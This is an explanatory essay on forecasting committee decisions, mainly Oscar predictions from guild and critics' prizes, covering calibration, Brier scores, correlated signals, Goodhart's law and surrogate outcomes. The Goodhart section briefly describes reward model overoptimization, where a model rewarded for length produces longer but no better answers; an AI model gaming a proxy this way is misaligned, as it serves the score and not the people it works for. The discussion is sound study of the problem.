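# Forecasting a committee's decision from earlier signals, and what it implies for reward models

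## What forecasting a committee involves

Forecasting a committee means estimating its decision before the committee announces it. A committee here is a group of any size that uses a rule to combine its members' separate judgments into one decision. Examples include a film academy counting ballots from several thousand members, an appeal court of nine judges taking a majority vote, and a scientific conference averaging its referees' scores. Journalists, lawyers, statisticians and bettors all make such forecasts, usually starting from public information available before the decision.

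The Academy Award for Best Picture is a convenient example. Members of the Academy of Motion Picture Arts and Sciences vote on it each winter, and other film bodies award their own prizes in the weeks before the ceremony. One is the Directors Guild of America, which is not affiliated with the Academy. *Predicting Competitions by Pairing Conditional Logistic Regression and Subjective Bayes* (Franck and Wilson, 2020) compared the guild's choices with the Academy's from 1950 to 2018 and found an odds ratio of 66.6. The odds of winning Best Picture were therefore about 67 times as high for a film that had won the guild's prize as for one that had not. For example, if a nominee without the guild's prize had a 5% chance of winning, a nominee with it would have about a 78% chance.

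The Academy's choice is the target judgment, the decision the forecaster cares about. The guild's prize is a precursor, an earlier, observable signal that correlates with the target judgment. For the 2019 award, Franck (a statistician) and Wilson (a journalist at *Time*) combined the guild's prize with whether each film had Oscar nominations for directing and for editing. Their model made *Roma* the favourite at 46% and gave *Green Book*, the eventual winner, a 3% chance.

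A forecaster predicts what the committee will decide, which may differ from what it ought to decide. Two days before the 2026 ceremony, the critic Linda Holmes said on Michigan Public (2026) that she wanted *Sinners* to win but expected *One Battle After Another* to. Her forecast was correct, and her own taste had no bearing on it.

### Why an earlier vote correlates with a later one

Sometimes an earlier signal comes from people who also vote on the final decision. Many Academy voters belong to the guild of their craft, as AwardsWatch's *2026 Oscar Predictions* points out, so a guild's result partly reflects the preferences of Academy voters. But many of the Academy's international voters belong to no guild, and the forecast treats them as the hard part of predicting the outcome.

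Two groups with no members in common can still agree because they look at the same evidence, as critics in New York and film editors in Los Angeles do when they watch the same films. In *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, Broomell and Budescu (2009) worked out how much agreement to expect from shared evidence alone. In their model, each judge takes a weighted average of the available cues and adds some random error. Two judges agree more when the cues are correlated and when the judges weigh them alike, and less when either judge is erratic. The correlation among the cues turned out to be central. Broomell and Budescu cite an older study in which thirteen managers and sales staff at *Time* magazine estimated how many pages the magazine would sell in a year. All thirteen used the same five pieces of information, and their estimates had an average correlation of 0.60.

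The remaining possibility is that the earlier result influences the later one. A guild prize brings publicity, and it may persuade undecided voters that a film is a serious contender. For the 2026 awards, a commentator at AwardsDaily (2025) predicted that a Directors Guild win for *One Battle After Another* would set off a cascade and give the film every prize after it, and noted that Academy voting would end only five days after the actors' awards on March 1. The film won the Directors Guild and Producers Guild prizes and then Best Picture, according to AwardsWatch's *98th Oscars*. But *Sinners* took the actors' prize for best cast, so any cascade was incomplete. Several groups of voters liking the same film would also produce a run of wins.

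The Writers Guild's 2026 awards announcement could not have influenced the Oscars, because it came on March 8, after Academy voting had closed according to AwardsDaily's dates. Writers Guild of America East's *2026 Writers Guild Awards* (2026) lists *Sinners* as the winner for original screenplay and *One Battle After Another* for adapted screenplay. Both films then won the matching Oscars; TheWrap's *‘One Battle After Another’ Wraps Up Oscar Season With Best Picture* reports the first win and AwardsWatch reports the second. The announcement was still a correct signal, though two matches in one year are thin evidence of anything general.

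A forecaster can use the correlation without knowing whether it comes from shared voters, shared evidence or influence, as long as the source keeps working as it did in the past. Someone who wants to change the outcome needs to know the source. Suppose the guild's accountants misread the count and gave the prize to the wrong film. If shared voters or shared evidence fully explained the correlation, the Academy would vote as it would have anyway. The mistake could help that film only if the prize itself influenced Academy voters.

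This matters to a studio deciding where to spend its money. A campaign that wins over directors who are also Academy members may well gain Oscar votes by changing those directors' opinions, with the guild's award as a by-product. Making a better film would also raise the chance of winning both prizes. Pursuing the guild's award for its own sake helps a film's Oscar chances only to the extent that Academy members respond to the award.

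### Scoring a forecast

A forecaster's accuracy, the share of their forecasts that come true, means little by itself. There were eight nominees for Best Picture in 2019. Someone who predicts that each one will lose is right about seven of them, or 87.5%, without having seen any of the films. That person is using a base-rate rule, which ignores the details of each case and always predicts the most common outcome.

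A forecaster who names the wrong winner gets two of the eight questions wrong and scores 75%. One who picks the right film every second year averages 87.5%, the same as someone who always answers "no". Yet picking the winner half the time is much better than chance, since a random pick would be right one time in eight. Accuracy doesn't reflect this because most of the questions are easy, so any reported accuracy should appear beside the base-rate rule's score on the same questions.

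Probability forecasts allow a finer test, which is calibration, or how closely the stated probabilities match how often the events happen. In *The Predictable Court*, a study of forecasts of the US Supreme Court, Stiglitz (2026) gives the example that outcomes a well-calibrated model is 75% sure of occur about 75% of the time. A single event can't settle whether a forecaster is calibrated. The 2019 model gave *Roma* a 46% chance of winning, and so a 54% chance of losing. Even the 3% it gave *Green Book* could have been accurate, because events with a 3% chance happen about once in 33 tries.

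A forecaster can be perfectly calibrated without knowing anything about films. Someone who gives each of eight nominees a 12.5% chance every year is perfectly calibrated, because exactly one in eight wins. A useful forecaster has to be calibrated while giving probabilities that differ from the base rate, and the Brier score rewards both. It is the average squared difference between each forecast probability and the outcome, which is coded 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and zero is perfect.

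Three of the 2019 forecasts show the arithmetic. The last column gives the squared gap for someone who had assigned every film 12.5%.

| Film | Forecast | Outcome | Squared gap | Squared gap at 12.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Roma* | 0.46 | 0 | 0.212 | 0.016 |
| *Green Book* | 0.03 | 1 | 0.941 | 0.766 |
| *BlacKkKlansman* | 0.11 | 0 | 0.012 | 0.016 |
| Average (Brier score) | | | 0.388 | 0.266 |

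Nearly all of the model's penalty comes from *Green Book*. Squaring the errors penalizes confident misses heavily, which discourages forecasters from overstating what they know. Over all eight nominees, the model scores 0.149 against 0.109 for the uniform guess, so in 2019 a forecast based on the guild's prize and 69 years of history did worse than one based on no information. If *Roma* had won, the model would have scored 0.041 and easily beaten the uniform guess. Telling a good forecaster from a lucky one requires an average over many contests, because a single contest is a very small sample.

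### When many signals agree

*One Battle After Another* had won prizes from the Producers Guild, the Directors Guild, the British film academy, the Critics Choice awards and the Golden Globes before the 2026 Oscars. If these five bodies share members, or watched the same films and read the same reviews, they will tend to make the same mistakes, so the fifth prize adds much less evidence than the first.

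The effective number of signals puts a figure on this: it is how many independent signals would carry as much information as a given set of correlated ones. Suppose k signals each estimate the same quantity, each with error variance v, and the errors of every pair have correlation r. The average of the k signals then has error variance v(1 + (k − 1)r)/k. The average of n independent signals of the same quality has error variance v/n. Setting the two equal and solving for n gives

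n = k / (1 + (k − 1)r).

With r = 0 the formula returns k, and with r = 1 it returns 1, however many signals there are. Ten signals with a correlation of 0.6 are equivalent to 10/6.4, or about 1.6, independent ones. Adding more signals with the same correlation barely helps, because n can never exceed 1/r, which here is 1.67. Clemen and Winkler (1985) analysed this problem in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* and described the upper bounds as "remarkably low". A correlation of 0.6 is not extreme, since Broomell and Budescu list studies of experts with correlations of 0.76 to 0.79 in medicine and 0.84 to 0.97 in sports forecasting.

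Some of the cleanest recent measurements come from panels of AI judges, language models that vote on a question as human raters would. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven developers whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The right answer was the majority answer of 100 human annotators, so the panel was in effect forecasting a committee. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so their nine votes carried about as much information as 2.2 independent votes. All nine models agreed on 319 of the 1,000 items and were right on 90.9% of those. Kohli calculates that nine independent voters of the same skill would be right 99.99% of the time when they all agreed.

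The effective number assumes that all pairs of judges have roughly the same correlation. It also measures how much a group adds to one of its own typical members, so a group of poor judges can have a high effective number and still be poor. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, warn that the number does not predict how accurate a majority vote will be. In their results for one set of 400 comparisons, a panel of ten weaker AI judges had an effective number of 3.75, and its majority was right 60% of the time (counting ties as errors). Three stronger judges had an effective number of only 1.41, but their majority was right 93% of the time.

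When a forecaster chooses another signal to add, its difference from the signals already in use matters as well as its accuracy. A signal that draws on different voters or evidence can improve a forecast more than another prize from a similar body, even if its record is slightly worse.

### The noise ceiling

A committee might decide the same case differently on another day, with one member absent or a few votes wavering. No amount of earlier information can predict this chance variation, so even the best forecaster will make some errors. The noise ceiling is the highest accuracy any forecaster could reach despite this variation.

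If a committee could decide each case many times, with no memory of its earlier decisions, and reached its more common verdict 80% of the time, the best possible forecaster would always name that verdict and be right in 80% of cases. Two separate runs of the committee would agree in only 68% of cases, because both would give the common verdict 64% of the time (0.8 × 0.8) and the rare one 4% of the time (0.2 × 0.2). A forecaster can therefore predict a committee's decision better than a second run of the committee would. Using the rate at which two panels agree as the upper limit on forecasting accuracy sets that limit too low.

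An accuracy of 75% would be close to perfect for this committee, but it would leave a lot of room for improvement if the committee almost always made the same decision twice. The ceiling on accuracy is usually unknown because most committees, like the Academy voting on Best Picture, decide each case only once. Conference peer review is a rare exception because organisers have given the same papers to two committees and compared the results.

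### Goodhart's law

A precursor that predicts well while people only watch it may predict less well once someone starts to optimize it. A proxy is a measurable quantity that someone optimizes in place of the target judgment, and a precursor that has predicted well for decades is an attractive choice. The British economist Charles Goodhart warned in 1975, writing about monetary policy, that an observed "statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once somebody puts pressure on it for purposes of control. This is known as Goodhart's law, and Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) argue in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* that the name covers at least four different mechanisms.

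A distributor who wants to own the next Best Picture winner might buy whichever film has already won the most prizes. The prize count is the proxy, and the Academy's vote is the target judgment.

*Regressional* Goodhart means that selecting for an imperfect proxy also selects for its errors. The film with the highest tally probably has strong support in the Academy, but its tally probably also reflects some luck, so the distributor should expect less support than the tally suggests. In the simplest version, the proxy equals the goal plus random noise. If the goal and the noise follow bell curves and vary equally, films that stand four points above average on the proxy will typically stand only two points above average on the goal. Manheim and Garrabrant regard this effect as unavoidable for any inexact measure. Buying the film with the highest tally is still the distributor's best bet.

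*Extremal* Goodhart means that the proxy's old relationship with the target can fail at extreme values. If a film won sixty prizes when no earlier film had won more than thirty, the prizes might come from dozens of small critics' groups whose taste doesn't help predict the Academy's. A forecaster couldn't learn this from the historical record, because it contains no such film.

*Causal* Goodhart means that intervening to raise the proxy can break or bypass its link to the goal. If the distributor successfully lobbies for a writers' prize announced after Academy voting closes, the tally goes up, but the announcement cannot change any votes.

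In *adversarial* Goodhart, other people exploit someone's reliance on the proxy to serve their own goals. Once sellers learn how the distributor chooses, they can seek the easiest prizes to win and charge more for the same films.

The distributor can run into the regressional and extremal problems just by choosing among finished films. The causal problem arises only when the distributor acts to change the tally, and the adversarial problem only when someone else has noticed the rule. The same applies to reward models, AI models trained on human comparisons to score how much people would approve of an output. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives a hypothetical case in which informative answers tend to be long, so a reward model may learn to favour length. Selecting for its score then yields longer answers that are no better.

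Overoptimization means pushing a proxy so far that the target judgment stops improving or gets worse. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, call the first case weak and the second strong, and prove that which one occurs depends on the distribution of the gap between proxy and goal. If very large gaps are extremely rare, a top score still mostly reflects merit, but if the distribution has a long tail, the highest scores can come mainly from error, and more optimization can do harm. These large errors are rare in ordinary cases, so a proxy can have an excellent record on ordinary cases and still do harm when optimized too far.

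## The Academy Awards: forecasting from guild and critics' prizes

Forecasters have an unusually long and tidy record of film awards to work from. Each winter the same bodies announce their winners in much the same order, with the Academy last. However, the Academy keeps its vote counts secret, so forecasters never learn by how much a film won.

### Who votes, and how the Academy counts

Nearly 11,000 people can vote for the Oscars, according to The Ringer's January 2026 comparison of the main precursor awards. They belong to branches for actors, directors, editors and other crafts. According to AwardsWatch, each branch chooses the nominees in its own field, and all the branches then vote on Best Picture.

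Many of these people also vote in a guild, but two of the guilds are larger than the Academy. The Directors Guild has about 19,000 members, so at least 8,000 can't vote for the Oscars. The actors' union, whose members choose the Actor Awards (formerly the Screen Actors Guild Awards), has about 160,000 members, of whom at most 7% could be Academy voters. The British film academy, BAFTA, shares some members with the American one. The Golden Globes have only about 300 voters, all international journalists. The critics who vote for the Critics Choice awards don't vote for the Oscars.

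In most categories each Academy member picks one nominee, and the nominee with the most votes wins. For Best Picture, members have instead ranked the nominees since the 2010 ceremony, when the Academy expanded the field from five to ten. If no film has more than half of the first choices, the accountants eliminate the film with the fewest and pass each of its ballots to that voter's next choice. They repeat this until one film has a majority.

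Suppose 100 voters rank three films, and film A gets 42 first choices, B gets 33 and C gets 25. Under the old rule, A wins because it has the most first choices. Under the new one, C is eliminated and its votes go to its supporters' next choices. If 18 of them prefer B to A, B wins by 51 to 49. A film with many admirers and many opponents can lose this way to one that most voters merely like. A precursor award that counts only first choices could therefore have a different winner even if the same people voted in both contests.

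The Producers Guild adopted a ranked ballot at the same time as the Academy. Adam Daniel, a film scholar quoted in Western Sydney University's *Plot twist* (2026), credits this similarity for the guild's good record on Best Picture. The lists of winners mildly support this explanation. The guild's choice won Best Picture in 13 of the 20 years before the change (65%) and in 14 of the 17 years since, through 2026 (82%), but with samples this small the rise could easily be luck.

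### The precursors' record

The Ringer's count covers the 24 ceremonies from 2002 to 2025. The Directors Guild's winner also won the Oscar for Best Director in all but three of those years. The Producers Guild missed the Best Picture winner seven times (71% accuracy), and the Critics Choice awards missed it eight times (67%). A random pick from the Best Picture nominees would have had between a one in five and a one in ten chance of being right, depending on the number of nominees that year.

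Forecasters could have foreseen one of the Directors Guild's three misses from the Oscar nominations. In 2013 the guild honoured Ben Affleck for *Argo*, but the Academy had not nominated him. The guild's record also depends slightly on which years are counted. FutureSearch's *How Predictable Are the Oscars?* (2026), which covers 26 years, puts the guild's accuracy at 85%, because its longer window includes 2001, when the guild chose Ang Lee and the Academy chose Steven Soderbergh. Not every earlier prize is useful for forecasting. The same analysis puts the accuracy of the National Board of Review, a New York body that also names a best director, at 4%.

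Over 24 years, the Critics Choice award was right only one time fewer than the producers' award. Shared voters can't explain the critics' accuracy, so it must come from shared evidence, from influence on Academy members, or from both.

A forecaster learns more from the two prizes together than from either alone. The following counts come from comparing the lists of winners for those 24 ceremonies.

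| Producers Guild and Critics Choice | Ceremonies | What won Best Picture |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the same film | 15 | That film 13 times, another film twice |
| Chose different films | 9 | The guild's choice 4 times, the critics' choice 3 times, neither twice |

The Producers Guild declared a tie in 2014 between *Gravity* and *12 Years a Slave*. The table counts that year as agreement because the critics also chose *12 Years a Slave*, the eventual winner, and The Ringer treats ties the same way. When the two bodies agreed, their film won 87% of the time, but when they split, the more accurate of the two was right less than half the time. They agreed again in 2026 on *One Battle After Another*, which won and brought the record to 14 out of 16. That record is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 62% to 98%.

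Some statistics make precursors look more predictive than they are. AwardsWatch reports that 47 of the past 54 Best Picture winners (87%) had a Golden Globe nomination for their screenplay, but a forecaster needs to know what share of the nominated films won Best Picture. If the Globes nominated five screenplays a year, 47 of the 270 nominated films won, or about 17%. The nomination is therefore useful mainly for ruling out films that lack it. The Globes also have two chances to match several Oscars, because they give separate prizes for drama and for musical or comedy, and The Ringer's combined figure counts them as right if either winner goes on to win the Oscar.

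Professional pundits combine all these signals by judgment. cprfilm's *Who is the Best at Predicting Oscar Winners?* collected 970 of their published predictions for the ceremonies from 2021 to 2025. The best pundits were right about 80% of the time. A simple program that took the majority's choice in each category, and guessed where there was no majority, averaged 81.8%. The gap between the best and worst pundits was eight percentage points. When cprfilm shuffled the pundits' results at random within each category, 48% of the shuffles produced a gap at least as large, so there is no good evidence that any of these pundits is better than the others.

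The pundits also tend to be wrong together. All eight chose Chadwick Boseman for Best Actor in 2021, and Anthony Hopkins won. The average correlation between two pundits' results was 0.46, from which cprfilm concludes that 102 predictions behave like about 24 independent ones. That seems to correct the wrong number. Correlation reduces the effective number of pundits, so that eight count as about 1.9 independent ones by the formula for the effective number of signals, but it doesn't reduce the number of categories on which each pundit is tested. The shuffling test does not rely on the estimate of 24, so its result stands.

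Accuracy varied far more between categories than between pundits. All 43 predictions for Best Director were correct, but only 48.8% of those for Best Actress were. With five nominees, a random guess is right 20% of the time, so the Best Actress predictions beat chance, although cprfilm calls them worse than flipping a coin. The pundits were all predicting the same five ceremonies, so the 43 Best Director predictions cover only five results.

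### Statistical models of the vote

A statistical model can weigh several precursors at once. The usual choice is a conditional logit, also called a multinomial logit, which treats each year as a contest with exactly one winner. It gives nominee i a score by adding up weights for the film's features:

s(i) = β₁x₁(i) + β₂x₂(i) + …

Each x is a fact about the film, such as 1 if it won the Directors Guild prize and 0 if it did not. The film's chance of winning is then

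P(i wins) = exp(s(i)) / Σ exp(s(j)),

where the sum runs over all of that year's nominees. The fitting procedure looks for the weights that make the actual past winners as probable as possible.

Dividing by the sum makes the chances add up to 100%. The 2019 forecast that favoured *Roma* came from an ordinary logistic regression, which lacks this constraint, and its eight chances added up to only 84%. When Franck and Wilson fitted a conditional logit to the same data, *Roma* fell from 46% to 34% and three other films rose from 11% to 20% each. *Green Book*, the winner, stayed at 3%. The Brier score over the eight films fell only from 0.149 to 0.147, which is still worse than a uniform guess would score.

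The model's comparison of any two films depends only on the features in which they differ. *Vice* and *Green Book* both had editing nominations and neither had won the guild's prize, but only *Vice* had a directing nomination. The model gave *Vice* a 20% chance and *Green Book* 3%, so in the model a directing nomination multiplied a film's chances by about seven. These weights are uncertain even with 69 years of data. Franck and Wilson's 95% interval for *Roma*'s chance ran from 15% to 60%.

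The statistician Iain Pardoe and the psychologist Dean Simonton used the conditional logit to predict the awards for picture, director, actor and actress. Their model picked 186 of the 268 winners from 1938 to 2004, which is the 69% accuracy that Spicer quotes in *I studied the evidence behind theories of Oscar success*. The model did better in later decades, when more precursors existed. *The Big Four* (Afonso, 2018) reports that its accuracy reached 79% for 1977 to 2006, with 93% for Best Director and 70% for Best Picture.

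Pardoe and Simonton also found that the weights change over time. A directing nomination became more important for Best Picture, and a previous Oscar increasingly hurt a leading actor's chances from the 1970s onwards. Franck and Wilson fit one set of weights to seventy years, so their model averages over voters who may have behaved quite differently. They acknowledge this and suggest letting the weights vary.

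Franck and Wilson instead added a way to include opinion. In 2019 some observers thought that Academy members resented Netflix, which distributed *Roma*, and no variable in the historical data captured that. In their method, the user states a personal probability for each film and chooses a weight ω between 0 and 1. The final forecast is ω times the historical model's probability plus (1 − ω) times the personal one. For example, a user who gave *Green Book* an 80% chance and weighted the two sources equally would get 0.5 × 3% + 0.5 × 80%, or about 41%. A user who set ω to 0.7 would have needed to give *Green Book* about the same 80% chance to put it ahead of *Roma*. The calculation helps show how wrong the model was, but it doesn't show that opinions improve forecasts. Testing that would require collecting opinions before the ceremony and scoring them over many years.

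### Too many variables, too few winners

Best Picture forecasters can choose from many possible predictors but get only one new winner a year to test them on. Franck and Wilson began with 47 candidate variables and 69 winners. Even if all 47 were worthless, two or three would be expected to pass the usual 5% significance test by chance. Franck and Wilson kept three, using a selection rule that penalizes extra variables, but regretted not having time for more checks on data the model had not seen.

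Afonso's master's thesis shows what can happen without such checks. Afonso fitted a separate model to each of the four major awards, with about eighteen candidate variables for each and only nine Best Picture winners. The models gave the highest probability to the actual winner in all 45 contests, but Afonso had used the same contests to build them. For Best Director, where the guild's prize fitted the results too perfectly for the software to handle, Afonso used a spreadsheet tool to find index weights that would produce 100% accuracy. Afonso acknowledges making no out-of-sample predictions and says that such a test would have been more trustworthy.

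In Afonso's Best Picture formula, a film's predicted chance of winning rises with the Directors Guild prize, a high score on the review site Rotten Tomatoes and a large number of other prizes. It falls with US box-office income, because low-grossing films had been winning. *Oppenheimer*, a later Best Picture winner, took the Directors Guild prize in 2024, had a Rotten Tomatoes score of 93% and had earned about $329 million in the US. In the formula, that income counts against the film about twice as much as the guild prize counts for it. Even if *Oppenheimer* had won 350 other prizes, the formula would give it less than one chance in a thousand of winning Best Picture.

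Pardoe's forecasts over roughly the same years as Afonso's data are a fairer guide to what models can do, because Pardoe updated the model annually and posted its predictions before each ceremony. By Afonso's count, 38 of the 45 predictions were correct (84%), including six of the nine for Best Picture. The 16-point gap between this and a perfect record gives a rough idea of how much of a perfect record can come from fitting a model to known results.

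### *Crash*, *Moonlight* and *Parasite*

The Producers Guild and the critics have twice since 2002 agreed on a film that lost Best Picture. They chose *Brokeback Mountain* in 2006, when *Crash* won, and *La La Land* in 2017, when *Moonlight* won. In 2020 they split between *1917* and *Once Upon a Time … in Hollywood*, and the Academy chose the Korean film *Parasite*, the first Best Picture winner not in English.

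Changes at the Academy might explain the second and third of these. *La La Land* had a record-tying 14 nominations but also vocal detractors, so under the ranked ballot it could have led on first choices and lost as other films were eliminated. Only the accountants who counted the votes know whether this happened. *Parasite* won as the Academy was inviting many more members from outside the United States. Neither change can explain *Crash*, which won before the ranked ballot and before most of the growth in membership. Some commentators blamed older voters' discomfort with *Brokeback Mountain*, a love story between two men, but without a vote count that is a guess.

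A rule found by searching through three or four upsets has the same weakness as a model with too many variables. For example, the actors' cast prize seems to predict such upsets because it went to *Crash*, *Parasite* and, in 2022, *CODA*, another surprise winner. The blogger Todd Thatcher reasoned similarly in 2026, when one film had won nearly all the major prizes. In *99th Academy Awards*, he instead called *Sinners* the "gut prediction", partly because it had just won the cast prize, but *Sinners* lost.

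The Academy's membership has grown by roughly 60% since January 2017, when it was 6,687 according to Afonso. The Ringer expects the Directors Guild to become less accurate as an increasingly international Academy honours film-makers whom the American guilds tend to overlook. That is reasonable, but it has not happened so far. At every ceremony from 2021 to 2026, the Directors Guild named the winning director and the Producers Guild the winning film, so a forecaster who had responded to *Parasite* by giving the guilds much less weight would have done worse in all six years.

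In 2026, the Academy also began requiring members to watch every nominee in a category before voting in its final round. This could help less-publicised nominees, but one ceremony is far too few to tell whether it does.

### The 2026 ceremony

The traditional precursors predicted the March 2026 results well, with an exception in the acting awards. *One Battle After Another* won six Oscars, including Best Picture (Cyprus Mail, *One Battle After Another takes best picture at the Oscars*, 2026). Its director, Paul Thomas Anderson, won the Directors Guild prize and then the Oscar. Jessie Buckley of *Hamnet* won Best Actress after winning the Critics Choice award and a Golden Globe.

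Best Actor was much harder to predict. Thatcher's *Oscar Predictions* records that Timothée Chalamet won the Critics Choice award and a Golden Globe, Robert Aramayo won the BAFTA and Michael B. Jordan won the Actor Award. Jordan won the Oscar, so a forecaster would have done better to follow the largest group of actors, who vote on the Actor Award, than to count prizes, which favored Chalamet.

Prediction markets turn such conflicting evidence into a probability. On Kalshi, a US exchange, traders buy contracts that pay a dollar if a stated event happens, so a price of 78 cents corresponds roughly to a 78% chance. Kalshi's *2026 Oscar recap* (2026) lists the prices when the ceremony began, and the favourites at that point won 19 of 24 categories. DeFi Rate's *Kalshi and Polymarket Generate Over $200M on Oscars* (2026) reports the same result for Polymarket, a rival exchange. Kalshi's success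 rate was slightly lower two years earlier, when 10 of 14 favourites won, according to its *2024 Oscar prediction recap* (2024).

Kalshi's recap gives a price for the favourite in every category but Best Documentary Feature, which is enough to check calibration.

| Favourite's price | Categories | Average price | Favourites that won |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% or more | 10 | 94% | 10 |
| 70% to 89% | 9 | 77% | 7 |
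| Below 70% | 4 | 59% | 2 |

The prices implied that 18.7 of the 23 favourites would win, and 19 did. The Brier score for these forecasts is 0.115. Giving each favourite an 80% chance would have scored 0.144, so the differences in the market's confidence were informative. One evening is weak evidence of calibration, especially as the outcomes were linked. In two of the misses, traders expected *One Battle After Another* to win for cinematography and *Sinners* to win the new award for casting, but *Sinners* won for cinematography and *One Battle After Another* won for casting.

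The table lists Best Live Action Short as a miss, as Kalshi does, but whether the forecast was right depends on how a tie is treated. The market's favourite tied for the award, and Kalshi had sold a separate contract on a tie, priced at about 1%. Polymarket's rules required a single winner and settled ties alphabetically, so people who had backed the same film there lost their money.

It's harder to say what the market added to freely available predictions. On the eve of the ceremony, cprfilm published a ballot based on the pundits' majority choices. It matched the market's favourites in 23 of the 24 categories. The exception was Best Animated Short, where the pundits were divided and cprfilm's program picked one of the contenders at random. That pick won, which gave the ballot 20 correct answers to the market's 19 if the tie counts as a miss for both. The pundits and traders both missed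 cinematography, casting and documentary feature. The market's advantage over the ballot was that it supplied probabilities, which showed that Buckley was close to certain to win and Jordan only slightly more likely than not.

Kalshi's markets were more accurate in the heavily traded categories. Kalshi suggests that this is because markets with more trading attract more knowledgeable people. But guilds, critics and the Globes all give matching prizes in these categories, so traders also have more evidence, and the volume of trading may have had little to do with the accuracy.

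### Does winning early change later votes?

The Prediction Report's *98th Academy Awards are here* (2026) reports that Jordan's price in the Best Actor market rose from 3.2% to 36% by March 4, after the Actor Awards on March 1. This multiplied his odds by 17. Traders had learned that a large group of actors preferred Jordan, and they would have revised their estimate even if every Oscar ballot had already been cast. The change in odds therefore does not mean that his support among Academy members grew 17-fold.

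News that arrives after voting closes can change a forecast without changing any votes. According to Kalshi, Jordan overtook Chalamet on March 6, at about the time Academy voting closed. His lead then grew as Chalamet's remarks about ballet and opera went viral. DeFi Rate quotes the investor Kevin O'Leary, who had a part in Chalamet's film and had bet on him, pointing out that voting had stopped "long before that controversy happened".

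A precursor can also move prices toward a nominee who then loses the Oscar. Stellan Skarsgård was the favourite for Best Supporting Actor for most of December, and *A different kind of Oscar gold* (Axios, 2026) reports that his price plunged when he missed an Actor Awards nomination. He then won a Golden Globe, and *Kalshi Oscars Odds* (Shepstone, 2026) reports that he briefly led again in mid-January, but Sean Penn won the Oscar.

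Evidence that early prizes sway Academy members would have to come from somewhere else. Early prizes do not set off an unstoppable cascade, since some nominees win several and still lose the Oscar. In 2025 Demi Moore won the Golden Globe, Critics Choice and Screen Actors Guild awards for *The Substance* but lost the Oscar to Mikey Madison. Early prizes could still have a weaker effect. The guilds also keep their vote counts secret, but if they published them, researchers could compare films that barely won a prize with films that barely lost it. The two groups would be about equally popular with the guild, so any difference in their later success would probably come from the prize itself.

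Experiments in other fields suggest that early prizes probably have some influence on Academy voters. In a 2006 study by Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts, more than 14,000 people chose songs by unknown bands to download. Only some could see how often earlier participants had downloaded each song. When the counts were visible, the gap between popular and unpopular songs was wider, and it was harder to predict which songs would become popular. Academy members are professionals who have usually heard a lot about the nominees already, so an early prize may affect them less, but it might still affect which films they watch.

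### Campaigning and the surrogate condition

Studios spend heavily on awards campaigns, and they court the early voters as well as the Academy's. The best-known example involves the television series *Emily in Paris*. In February 2021 the *Los Angeles Times* reported that Paramount had flown more than 30 of the 87 members of the Hollywood Foreign Press Association, which then chose the Golden Globes, to France in 2019, where they visited the set and stayed at a luxury hotel. The series later received two Globe nominations. The report also revealed that the association had no Black members. After the report, NBC dropped its broadcast of the 2022 Globes, and a larger group of voters eventually replaced the association.

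The trip may have helped the series win those nominations, though nobody knows how the journalists would have voted without it. Its effect on other voters is even less clear. A few months later, *Emily in Paris* received an Emmy nomination for best comedy series from the Television Academy, whose members had not been on the trip. The Globe nominations may have helped by publicising the series, or Emmy voters may have just liked a popular programme.

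The Academy tries to limit direct pressure on its members by restricting how film companies may contact them and banning gifts. In 2010 it barred Nicolas Chartier, a producer of *The Hurt Locker*, from the ceremony for emailing voters to ask them to support the film over a much more expensive rival. The film still won Best Picture. In 2017 the Academy withdrew a sound mixer's nomination for telephoning voters in his branch, and in 2023 it tightened its rules after an unusually personal campaign for the actress Andrea Riseborough. These rules don't cover how studios treat the voters for other prizes.

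Statistics on campaign spending are scarce and hard to interpret. Afonso cites Jay Prag and James Casavant's 1994 study of 195 films, which found that films with larger marketing budgets won more awards. But studios have good reason to spend more on films that already look like winners, which would produce the same correlation even if the advertising changed no one's mind.

A studio thinking of courting the early voters needs to know whether winning their prize is a good substitute for winning over the Academy. Medical researchers face a similar problem when they want to test a drug without waiting years to see which patients die. They often measure a surrogate, such as blood pressure or tumour size, that responds sooner. In 1989 the biostatistician Ross Prentice set out when this is safe. The surrogate must predict the final outcome, and once its value is known, knowing which treatment the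 patient received must tell the researcher nothing more about that outcome. In symbols, with Z for the treatment, S for the surrogate and T for the outcome,

P(T | S, Z) = P(T | S).

In causal terms, the treatment should affect the outcome only through the surrogate. A surrogate can predict the outcome extremely well and still fail this condition. Irregular heartbeats after a heart attack are a warning sign of sudden death, so doctors in the 1980s prescribed drugs that suppressed them. A large trial then found that two of these drugs suppressed the irregular beats but increased deaths.

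For a film, Z is the campaign, S is the early prize and T is the Best Picture Oscar. Suppose that films with the prize win the Oscar 40% of the time and films without it win 5% of the time. A studio's film has a 20% chance of the prize, so its chance of the Oscar is 0.2 × 40% + 0.8 × 5%, or 12%. Flying the prize's voters to Paris would raise the film's chance of the prize to 60%. If Prentice's condition holds, its chance of the Oscar would then rise to 0.6 × 40% + 0.4 × 5%, or 26%.

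But suppose the prize has no influence on Academy members and only reflects how good they will think the film is. The trip then leaves the chance of the Oscar at 12%, but it makes the prize weaker evidence that the film will win. In a third of the cases where the film wins the prize, it would have won without the trip, and its chance of the Oscar is 40%. In the other two thirds, it won the prize because of the trip, and its chance of the Oscar is only 5%. Overall, the film has about a 17% chance of the Oscar if it wins the prize. Someone who knew about both the trip and the prize would therefore give a different forecast from someone who knew only about the prize, which the condition rules out.

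The condition also fails when a campaign wins over directors who vote in both contests. The film gains their Oscar votes even if it narrowly loses the guild's prize, so a studio that judged the campaign by the prize alone would think it had wasted its money.

The studio can't tell from past results which of these situations it is in. The rate at which past prize winners went on to win the Oscar reflects the ways those films won their prizes, so it may not apply to a film that wins the same prize in a new way.

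## The US Supreme Court: forecasting votes and rulings

Unlike the Academy, the US Supreme Court publishes each justice's vote in almost every case it hears in full. A forecaster can therefore study how each justice tends to vote and, when a forecast fails, see which votes it got wrong. The Court also decides about 60 such cases a year, while the Academy chooses only one Best Picture.

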